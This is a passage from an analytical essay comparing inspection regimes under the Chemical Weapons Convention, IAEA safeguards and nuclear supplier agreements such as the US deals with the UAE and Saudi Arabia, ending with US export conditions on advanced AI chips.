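These sites are in 80 countries, so the other 113 parties have no plants open to routine industry inspection. In 2025 the OPCW again carried out 200 industry inspections, in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Before the pandemic it did 241 a year, and it plans to return to that number in 2027.

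One rule favours countries with large industries. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants combined, the yearly limit on inspections in a country is three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 such sites could therefore have up to five of them inspected in a year, or one in eight, while a country with 1,000 could have only 20 inspected, or one in fifty.

Even so, the powerful states accept far more inspection under the Convention than they do under the NPT. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The IAEA had only two Chinese plants under safeguards that year.

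### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cannot reach undeclared sites, but a challenge inspection can go to any location in another party's territory.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its inspection request, with the information behind it, to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council. The director-general must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 of 41, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

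The accused state has more power over timing and access. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it can take up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them in, or five days including the 12 hours' notice. The inspectors then have 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more. Under managed access, the state can remove papers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

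In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a stricter American draft treaty, with short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about inspectors at their own secret sites. Managed access was partly an answer to that worry.

No party had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. There are several plausible reasons for this reluctance:

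- An accuser has to share information, which may expose its intelligence sources.
- Five days may be long enough to move a small stock, and a cheat that passed inspection would be harder to accuse again.
- The Council can review whether a request was abusive and consider making the accuser pay.
- The accused state can request an inspection in return.

Governments have also found other ways to investigate. After a suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. But the OPCW already had a fact-finding mission for Syria, which could examine the attack without one.

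Sudan is a more recent example. The United States alleges that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in the civil war, and in July 2026 Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). The director-general had told the Council in March that no government had made a "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action and that OPCW staff could not act on their own initiative. Governments seem unlikely to have held back for fear of a Sudanese counter-inspection. The danger of working in a war zone and the difficulty of proving the case are more convincing reasons.

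Sudan lost its seat on the Council in November. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) treats this as a diplomatic setback, but Rwanda lost its seat at the same time, so ordinary rotation may be part of the explanation.

### Where the equality frays

The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

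Developing countries have a different complaint, about export controls. More than 40 governments coordinate their controls on chemical exports through the Australia Group, which predates the CWC and is separate from it. Iran and others object that these controls restrict trade with states that have accepted all the convention's inspections, although under Article XI its members promise not to hamper those states' economic development. In 2011 the convention's members agreed on a framework for carrying out that article, and the OPCW has reported on progress each year, most recently in a separate paper (OPCW, 2025). The complaint resembles the one about nuclear suppliers, but it has not stopped the critics from joining the convention. India, which used to make the same complaint, joined the Australia Group in 2018.

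The largest departure from equal treatment involves Syria. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, led the United States to threaten air strikes, so its membership was closer to imposed inspection than to free consent. After the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, the Executive Council set Syria a much faster destruction schedule than other members had. A 2016 decision added inspections twice a year at each of two research sites, with "full and unfettered access to all buildings".

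The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stocks, but the declaration was false. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant and four research sites. Its forces also kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Some of the attacks used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. A government can wage chemical war with chlorine even after inspectors have eliminated its sarin and mustard gas (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons*). In April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

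Inspectors made the big discoveries only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024 and a more cooperative government took over. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). As in Iraq, special access had achieved much less while the government was hiding things.

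Cooperation has not resolved every problem. Inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard a month earlier. In March, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised about Syria's declarations were still open. The United States has since halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz.

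According to The Century Foundation, a joint OPCW-UN panel concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had carried out at least three chlorine attacks, which Assad's government denied. Russia blocked the panel's renewal in 2017. The following year the CWC's members voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Its team has blamed the Islamic State group as well as Assad's forces.

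This mandate covers only Syria. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and OPCW laboratories have confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian battlefield contain CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare. But the OPCW has no mandate to identify who used it, and its director-general says that extending this power to another country would take a separate decision by the members. Syria has therefore faced a kind of investigation that Russia so far has not, although the treaty's rules are the same for both.

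### Does equality explain the membership?

The similar totals for the two treaties conceal some different choices.

| State | NPT | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Joined and destroyed its stocks |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Joined |
| Egypt | Joined | Never joined |
| North Korea | Joined, then announced its withdrawal | Never joined |
| Israel | Never joined | Signed but has not ratified |
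| South Sudan | Never joined | Never joined |

The NPT's total still includes North Korea. The CWC includes India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, but not Egypt or North Korea, so these four cancel out. The CWC's two extra members are the Cook Islands and Niue, small Pacific states that are not separate parties to the NPT. Equal rules therefore have not produced a meaningfully larger membership.

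Equal rules may have helped the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gain members faster than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The CWC had more than 180 members within ten years, which the Arms Control Association calls unparalleled for an arms control treaty. The NPT had about 110 after its first ten years. But there were fewer countries then, and the Cold War was still going on. Even France and China, which the NPT favours, did not join until 1992.

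The CWC has a stronger record on acceptance of inspection than on membership. All its members have accepted challenge inspection, whereas the IAEA's Additional Protocol was in force in only about 146 states in 2026. But this may be because a government cannot join the CWC without accepting challenge inspection, while the protocol is optional. If challenge inspection had been optional, many CWC members might have declined it.

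India is the best evidence that equality matters. After rejecting the NPT, it joined the CWC at the start, admitted to having chemical weapons and destroyed them under inspection. A government that sincerely objected to unequal rules would do this, but so would one that had little use for chemical weapons and wanted to keep the option of nuclear ones.

The low military value of chemical weapons seems the strongest rival explanation for the CWC's wide acceptance. The United States and the Soviet Union built large arsenals during the Cold War, but neither is known to have used them, according to the US National Defense University. In 1990, before the CWC existed, they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. They could accept an equal ban because they had already decided they could do without most of these weapons. The nuclear powers had made no such decision about nuclear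 weapons when they negotiated the NPT. Low military value may therefore explain both why the CWC's rules are equal and why so many states accepted them.

But it does not explain why governments let inspectors into commercial plants. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans everyone from having a weapon that most armed forces saw little use for, yet that treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol until the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because of the risk to commercial secrets.

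Industry's role may account for some of the difference. Chemical companies advised the CWC's negotiators and hosted trial inspections, and the final rules on notice, thresholds and confidentiality suited them reasonably well. The main American chemical trade association then lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. American drug companies were much more hostile to the biological protocol. Another reason is that biological weapons are harder to inspect for, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria.

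Trade limits gave states another reason to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered most Schedule 2 chemicals. Schedule 3 exports to non-members require only a certificate of peaceful use. In 2023 members reported transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The chemicals under the stricter rule thus made up less than 2% of this trade by weight, although they may be worth more per tonne. Seven members reported selling Schedule 3 chemicals to three of the four states outside the convention.

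The threat of losing trade probably mattered to large producers such as the United States, which ratified four days before the convention took effect. It mattered less to most other members, since only 59 reported any Schedule 2 trade in 2023. Many of the rest had no weapons and no plants to inspect, so joining either treaty required little of them, and their membership is weak evidence that states accept equal rules more readily. States with something to lose are more informative, but their choices differed. India and Pakistan accepted the equal treaty after refusing the unequal one, while Egypt accepted the unequal treaty but refused the equal one because of Israel.

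## Can the burden of inspection follow a state's activities instead of its status?

For states without nuclear weapons, the burden of inspection already largely follows their activities. According to the IAEA, about 183 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in June 2025, and 99 of them also had the small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. More than half of the states that must accept safeguards therefore have very few inspection obligations in practice.

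### How much is a small quantity?

A state qualifies only if it stays within limits for each type of material. The table gives the limits for three levels of enrichment, calculated from the standard figures in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009).

| Material | Most a state can hold |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.1 kg |
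| Uranium enriched to 20% | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 125 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% uranium-235 or less) | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single allowance of one kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than 20% counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. So 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% count as one kilogram (125 × 5 × 0.04²).

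The one-kilogram limit for plutonium is cautious, since it is an eighth of a significant quantity, but the ten-tonne limit for natural uranium is not. Ten tonnes contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant that left 0.3% in the tails could get about 41 kilograms of that into weapons-grade uranium, well above the significant quantity of 25. The limit is safe only if the state has no enrichment plant, which is why the protocol has a second condition about nuclear facilities.

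### Taking it on trust

Under the original 1974 text, the IAEA could not check either condition for itself. A state could even build a reactor, as long as it gave six months' notice before putting nuclear material into it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole*.

By 2005, 76 states had these protocols in force. ElBaradei told the Board that the best solution was to abolish them, which would have meant regular accounts and routine inspections even for the smallest states. The Board chose a milder reform that September. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the result:

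| Duty | Original protocol | Revised protocol | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report on all nuclear material | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections to check that report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of a new reactor | Six months before nuclear material goes in | On the decision to build | On the decision to build |
| Regular accounts and routine inspections | No | No | Yes |

This seems a sensible compromise. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from the monthly accounts of a country whose only nuclear material is some shielding in hospital equipment. Their right to visit places very little burden on that country, and without it they would have only the government's word that the exemption is justified.

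The IAEA needed each state's agreement to change an existing protocol. Fifteen states still had the old text at the end of 2024, and thirteen still had it by June 2025. In an IAEA statement that September, Grossi told the Board that Grenada had since decided to amend its protocol. The agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about states with the old text. In June 2026, the European Union was still urging the remaining states to change theirs.

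Most of these states accepted a heavier duty without being forced to. But it took them two decades, and the new duty is so light that their agreement is weak evidence of how states with a real nuclear industry would react.

### A country builds its first reactor

Suppose a country with a revised protocol decides in 2027 to build a power reactor, which will start up in 2035.

Before 2027, the state must submit an initial report and, if it trades in uranium or thorium, a yearly summary of imports and exports. Inspectors can visit to check the initial report, normally with a week's notice, and can ask for a special inspection.

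Once the government decides to build a reactor, it must tell the IAEA, and the protocol's exemptions end. The government and the agency then negotiate detailed inspection arrangements. The government must also supply the reactor's design information, which inspectors can check on site during construction.

Before the first fuel arrives, the government must notify the IAEA of any shipment above one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A first load of 80 tonnes at 4% would be 128 effective kilograms (80,000 × 0.04²), so the IAEA can send someone to check the fuel as workers unpack it.

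From 2035 the country has the full set of duties. It must report changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month they happen in, and send the results of each stocktaking within 30 days. Routine inspection of the reactor can take up to 50 person-days a year, or one-sixth of a "man-year". If the country later built a plant that handled plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling for that plant would be at least 450 person-days. A site with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year.

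Closing the reactor would not immediately restore the exemption. The spent fuel would contain far more than one kilogram of plutonium, so the country would stay above the limit until it sent the fuel abroad.

Under the original protocol, the same country could have started building in 2027 and not told the IAEA until about six months before loading fuel. Inspectors would have missed years of construction, when it is easiest to see how the pipes and storage areas fit together.

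### Saudi Arabia gives up its exemption

The Board approved Saudi Arabia's protocol in June 2005, just before the rules changed. It did so because the kingdom met the criteria, although members already considered the old text a weakness. The United States, the European Union and Australia had pressed the kingdom to give up the protocol or allow inspections. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* quotes a Saudi minister's reply that the kingdom would provide more information "only if all other parties" to the protocol did the same.

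This argument for equal treatment was fair as far as it went, since about 75 other states had the same exemption. It was also convenient for Saudi Arabia, whose agreement took effect with the old protocol in January 2009, more than three years after the Board had stopped approving that text.

In September 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that Saudi Arabia would give up the protocol. A small research reactor in Riyadh was nearly finished by then, and The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities* explains that putting nuclear material into it would have ended the exemption anyway. According to VOA, the minister later said the kingdom had made the formal request in July 2024. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024 (IAEA, 2024). Fifteen other states still had the old text, so Saudi Arabia had evidently stopped insisting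 that all states act together.

The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* interprets the announcement as a concession in talks about normalising relations with Israel. That may explain the timing, but the reactor would have forced the change eventually. Under the revised text, the exemption would have ended when the kingdom decided to build the reactor, rather than when the reactor was almost ready for use.

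Saudi Arabia may now accept further inspection duties that depend on its nuclear activities. In July 2026 it reached a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that would let it enrich uranium. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that Grossi said the IAEA would get extra powers over uranium conversion (the step before enrichment), enrichment and reprocessing. Inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already on site.

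But The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that this short-notice access applies only at declared sites, and that Saudi Arabia has not signed an Additional Protocol. The text commits the kingdom to enrich only at covered sites, but these extra powers would not help inspectors find out whether it was enriching elsewhere. A state can easily escape a duty that begins when it starts an activity if nobody can look for that activity. As of November 2026, American lawmakers had not yet approved the agreement, and the IAEA's Board had not yet approved the inspection text.

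### Judging the whole state

The IAEA's state-level approach concentrates inspection on a country's quickest routes to a bomb. This allows finer distinctions than the small quantities protocol, which a state either has or doesn't have.

Suppose two countries have identical reactors, but one could build a plant to separate plutonium within two years and the other would need more than five. If inspectors considered only the reactors, they would treat them alike. Under the state-level approach, they would normally give the first country's spent fuel more attention.

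Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA make these estimates consistent by defining a model secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material and a list of the equipment and knowledge needed to build the plant. Analysts compare a country's industry with this model, then set a goal for covering each route to a bomb and a target for detecting each step on it. A team assigned to the country chooses inspections that will meet the targets and that the country's safeguards agreement allows, and senior managers review the plan.

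So far this has barely changed the amount of inspection. The IAEA reported in 2025 that the expected number of field visits had stayed the same or fallen in almost all the states where it had applied the latest method, and had risen slightly in a few.

The IAEA maintains that the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". However, the method is only partly based on a country's activities. The goals depend on the country's technical capabilities, but also on its type of safeguards agreement, which reflects its status under the NPT, and on the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it. That conclusion depends partly on whether the country has accepted the Additional Protocol, which is supposed to be voluntary.

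### The objections since 2012

*Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how governments began to question the approach seriously that year. They wanted to know which states it would cover and whether the IAEA could vet all the data it would need. They also asked whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use elsewhere. Russia was the most prominent critic, but others, including Brazil, also had doubts.

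Russia objected mainly to the use of information from third parties, including other governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia asked whether this would make safeguards biased and subjective. The objection is serious because governments with good satellites and spies can choose which suspicions to pass on. Some of these governments are nuclear-weapon states that face almost no inspection themselves. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq showed that a close relationship with one country's intelligence service can do a lot of damage.

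An inspectorate that ignored outside information would depend on what states chose to tell it, which is how the IAEA missed Iraq's programme before 1991. Egypt's undeclared experiments came to light because the IAEA followed up published information. A reasonable compromise is for inspectors to use outside information to help decide where to look, but to base their findings on what they measure there. An unfair tip could then lead to some unnecessary visits, though the suspicion alone might still harm the country's reputation.

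Judgement was also part of the system long before 2012. The standard agreement's formulas set only the maximum amount of routine inspection. Within that limit, the IAEA can consider how well a state accounts for its nuclear material, how its plants fit together and how much it relies on other countries for material. The newer method may have made these judgements more uniform in the 45 states where the IAEA had applied it by mid-2025, because analysts compared them all with the same model plant.

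Outsiders can't easily check this. The detailed instructions are internal, and the standard agreement forbids the IAEA to share what it learns in one country with another. A government that suspects it gets more inspection than a similar neighbour therefore can't compare the two. It can ask for consultations if inspectors concentrate too much on particular plants, but that provision covers only differences between plants within one country. The inability to compare countries seems to me a bigger weakness than the use of judgement itself.

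The method has little direct effect on Russia, since the IAEA inspects only one storage site there. Russia may be more concerned about its partners, or about Western influence over the agency. In 2026 its Permanent Mission to the UN still called state-level approaches "merely an experiment", and wanted the IAEA's leadership to submit a full report for the Board to decide on. Yet experts from Russia and Brazil, among other countries, helped to develop the method. The two countries may have taken part to monitor the work, but their help suggests that the dispute is as much about who authorises the method as about whether it can work.

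Brazil has a more direct interest. Without an Additional Protocol, it cannot get the IAEA's broader conclusion, and the type of conclusion affects the goals the agency sets. Brazil could reasonably see this as a penalty for refusing something optional. The IAEA could reply that it needs to check declared material more closely in a country where it has fewer ways to look for undeclared material.

### What would make a threshold fair?

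States are more likely to accept a threshold as fair if they can measure which side of it they are on. A threshold set in kilograms of plutonium is easy to measure against. A decision to build a reactor is vaguer, because a government can spend years on studies and contracts before it acknowledges a decision. An estimate of how quickly a country could make a bomb is vaguer still, even with a standard model. Other countries also need some assurance that a state claiming to be below the threshold is below it, which the original small quantities protocol could not provide.

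Where the line is drawn also matters. The one-kilogram limit for plutonium is clearly related to the amount a bomb needs, much as the CWC's production thresholds depend on how dangerous a chemical is. The NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 separates the countries that already had the bomb from everyone else. Bush's 2004 proposal on enrichment technology had the same flaw, although it referred to an activity, because it would have favoured countries that had already built full-scale, working plants.

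A useful test of a threshold is whether negotiators could defend the same number if different countries were above it. It can pass even if only a few countries exceed it. Japan is inspected far more than Ghana, but Ghana would get the same treatment if it built the same industry.

The mismatch between nuclear inspection and nuclear activity is clearest in the states with the most activity. France has more than 50 power reactors. At 50 person-days each, the standard formula would allow over 2,500 person-days of routine inspection a year at those reactors alone, though the actual number would probably be much lower because the formula sets a maximum. In 2024 IAEA inspectors spent 61 person-days at French plants, none at a power reactor. Under a rule based only on civilian nuclear activity, France and the United States would be among the most inspected countries.

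## Will states accept inspection as the price of buying technology?

A supplier condition applies only to states that buy, unlike a treaty threshold, which applies to every party that crosses it. The seller writes inspection into a contract or an export licence, and the buyer agrees because it wants the goods. If the buyer later shuts the inspectors out, the seller can withhold fuel and spare parts and refuse future orders. Nobody has to negotiate a treaty or win a vote at the IAEA. The seller rarely opens many of its own facilities to inspection in return.

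Buyers consent to inspection as people consent to the terms of most purchases. How freely they consent depends on how badly they need the technology and on who else sells it.

### From one plant to the whole country

The first inspection conditions on nuclear sales covered only the item sold. When Canada supplied Pakistan's first power reactor, inspectors could monitor the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it made, but they had no right to see what Pakistan built itself.

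Brazil accepted inspection of the nuclear technology it bought from West Germany while running an uninspected enrichment programme of its own. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants and two reactors, with plans for six more. The United States could not stop the sale but persuaded West Germany to require safeguards on the technology it transferred, according to Squassoni and Fite. A few years later Brazil's navy began developing its own centrifuges, which no supplier's contract covered.

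The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed that gap in 1992 by requiring buyers to accept comprehensive safeguards, which also cover whatever a buyer has made itself. Most buyers already had this obligation under the NPT, so the rule mattered mainly for the few that did not.

Requiring comprehensive safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply probably helped persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept them. Germany announced in 1990 that it would soon demand such safeguards from its customers, and the two countries accepted them in December 1991, though their growing trust in each other was at least as important. The rule did not work on India, Pakistan or Israel, which all kept their nuclear weapons. It also allowed suppliers to honour older contracts. China built several more reactors in Pakistan, saying it had promised them before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but this claim was disputed.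 The group gave India a waiver in 2008.

### A clause for two members

The group was slower to set firm conditions for enrichment technology. In the guidelines published by the IAEA (2003), it asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" and to encourage alternatives to national plants. In 2011 the group replaced this request with a list of criteria. Under the current text, published by the IAEA, suppliers should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets all the criteria, the first of which is membership of the NPT.

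The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines also require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", to apply suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement. That wording fits Argentina and Brazil, which have a regional arrangement, ABACC, but no Additional Protocol. "Pending" implies that they will eventually sign one, but the clause sets no deadline, and neither has signed in the fifteen years since it was adopted.

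Both countries belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded it. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa chaired the group in succession after 2022, and Argentina then chaired it again.

Egypt also refuses the protocol, but it is not a member and got no such clause. Speaking for the Arab Group at the 2026 NPT review conference, Egypt asked that supplier arrangements impose no "undue restraints" on peaceful nuclear energy. Denmark found the phrase subjective and unclear and wanted to delete it. The Arab Group's complaint seems fair on procedure, since most countries that must meet the suppliers' conditions have no vote on them.

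The guidelines are not legally binding either, so each government decides how strictly to follow them.

### What the UAE gave up and Saudi Arabia kept

The United States adds its own conditions. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before any major nuclear export and sets nine criteria for the agreement. Under these criteria, safeguards on what the United States supplies must be permanent, and the buyer needs American consent to enrich or reprocess American material.

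The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted much more than this in 2009, in the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009). Article 7 bans enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the country, whoever supplied the equipment. The UAE also had to give up its small quantities protocol and bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. If the IAEA ever stopped applying safeguards there, the United States could review plant designs, demand records and send its own inspectors, though the UAE had to accept the individuals chosen.

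If the UAE materially breaks these terms, the United States can end cooperation and demand its goods back, although it must pay fair market value for them. A reactor that has been running for ten years is unlikely to be shipped back, so the more realistic threat is to stop supplying fuel and parts.

Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade and refused similar terms throughout. In July 2026 it signed an agreement without them.

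| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment in the country | Banned | Possible after a two-year joint study, to 5% at first and perhaps 20% after a second study |
| American enrichment technology | Ruled out | Possible, but without centrifuge design data |
| Additional Protocol | Required before any exports | Not required |
| Inspection beyond ordinary safeguards | Across the country, under the protocol | At sites of US-Saudi cooperation |

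The IAEA can make short-notice visits to those sites and take environmental samples there, and Saudi Arabia must give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. But the Arms Control Association points out that the arrangement does not appear to cover uranium mines the kingdom runs by itself. If a visit does not settle an inspector's question, the two governments promise only to consult the agency about what to do next.

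Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, views the deal more favorably. The joint study must consider proliferation risk as well as economics, and its coverage of uranium conversion would make it harder for Saudi Arabia to build up feed material for a secret plant. Nephew also argues that Washington has a veto over Saudi projects because they require American consent throughout.

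That veto may not last. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years if the study goes against enrichment. Outsiders cannot check this because two side letters remain classified. If the report is right, the deal would delay but not rule out a Saudi enrichment programme without inspections under the protocol.

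Washington may also struggle to reconcile the deal with the suppliers' guidelines, which it had promoted. Saudi Arabia has neither a protocol nor a regional arrangement like ABACC. American lawyers could argue that the new inspection agreement counts as "appropriate safeguards" under the clause that accommodates Argentina and Brazil. But the clause accepts such safeguards only "pending" a protocol, which would be awkward because Saudi Arabia has not agreed to sign one later.

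### Why the terms got softer

The Trump administration blamed earlier American "inaction and indecision" for letting competitors get ahead, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. China, France, Russia and South Korea all sell nuclear power technology. A Saudi commentator quoted in Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* warned that the kingdom could turn to China if the United States pushed too hard.

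The threat to buy elsewhere is credible for reactors but less so for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Both have a commercial reason not to supply it, since a customer that makes its own fuel buys less of theirs. The United States may therefore have conceded more than the competition required.

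The United States had other reasons to be generous. Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, sees the agreement mainly as a way to keep Saudi Arabia in the American camp. The day after the signing was complete, President Trump announced that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries have recognised Israel. That condition is unrelated to inspection and does not appear in the agreement's text.

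The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, and it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect in December, but noted that the Congress elected in November could still make it hard to carry out.

### What happens to the earlier buyer

The UAE anticipated this problem. Its agreement contains an American assurance, modelled on one given to Egypt in 1981, that its terms will be no less favourable than those in any US nuclear cooperation agreement with another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The Saudi deal seems to be the kind of case the assurance was meant for. The assurance lets the UAE ask to reopen its terms, but any change requires both governments' consent, so the UAE cannot release itself from Article 7 on its own.

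After the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with an enrichment programme, the Emirati ambassador reportedly told Ed Royce, an American congressman, that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its promise not to enrich. "Your worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich," Royce recalled him saying, according to Arab News. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position. Royce's account is weak evidence of what the UAE intended, because he opposed the Iran deal and had a reason to repeat the remark. In practice, the UAE kept its promise and finished four South Korean-built reactors at Barakah.

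The UAE gave up little by making the promise, because it had no enrichment programme. In return it got a working nuclear power station, while Saudi Arabia has yet to start building one. The bargain may therefore still have been a good one for the UAE, even though Saudi Arabia got better terms by waiting. But the next buyer will have noticed that the United States relaxed its conditions when Saudi Arabia refused them.

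Unequal terms can also make it harder to get concessions from states that are not customers. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face. The Arms Control Association expects that pressing Iran to accept an Additional Protocol will be harder when the United States does not ask Saudi Arabia to accept one.

### Conditions on AI chips

A seller of advanced AI chips has more leverage than a seller of reactors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how few companies the chip supply chain depends on. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The United States has used its position in this supply chain to require export licences even for many chips made abroad.

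American officials check some licensed exports by visiting the buyer to see whether the goods are at the declared location and the buyer is using them as promised. They need the host government's permission for these end-use checks, and for a long time China was slow to give it.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department said that if a government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, the department would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days it would move to put the company on the Entity List, which can cut off those exports almost entirely. China began to allow checks, and that December the department took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not cooperated.

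The checks covered many kinds of goods besides chips, but they are one of the clearest examples of how a supplier condition works. Beijing let the inspectors in because its companies would otherwise have lost business, though it continued to denounce American export controls. Russia faced the same rule but had little American trade left to lose after invading Ukraine.

### The country tiers

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy them almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 chips through 2027 unless buyers obtained special authorisation.

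A data-centre operator in a middle-group country could buy chips outside the national limit by becoming a "validated end user". It then had to meet security standards, report regularly on its chips and let American officials review its sites. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, so the rule depended partly on activity, but a country's group mattered far more than what it did with the chips.

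Many governments disliked their place in the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission objected that the rule divided the single market. Poland, a NATO ally placed in the middle group, complained publicly, as did Switzerland. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also attacked the rule because it would have lost sales.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status" and would have burdened American companies. Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered at least as much as resentment in countries such as Poland. Still, this is a rare case of a supplier citing its customers' resentment as a reason to drop a condition. Since the rule never took full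 effect, we don't know whether the middle group would have complied. I suspect they would have, because most of them had nowhere else to buy chips of the same quality.

### Bargains in the Gulf

Without the tiers, the United States went back to negotiating country by country. The Gulf states had already shown what they would accept in 2024, when the Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and took a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, with security assurances that the US and Emirati governments helped arrange.

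During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The press reported plans to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times as many as the old rule would have allowed the whole country over three years without special authorisation. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. The governments have not published the full terms, so it is hard to tell how much physical inspection they involve.

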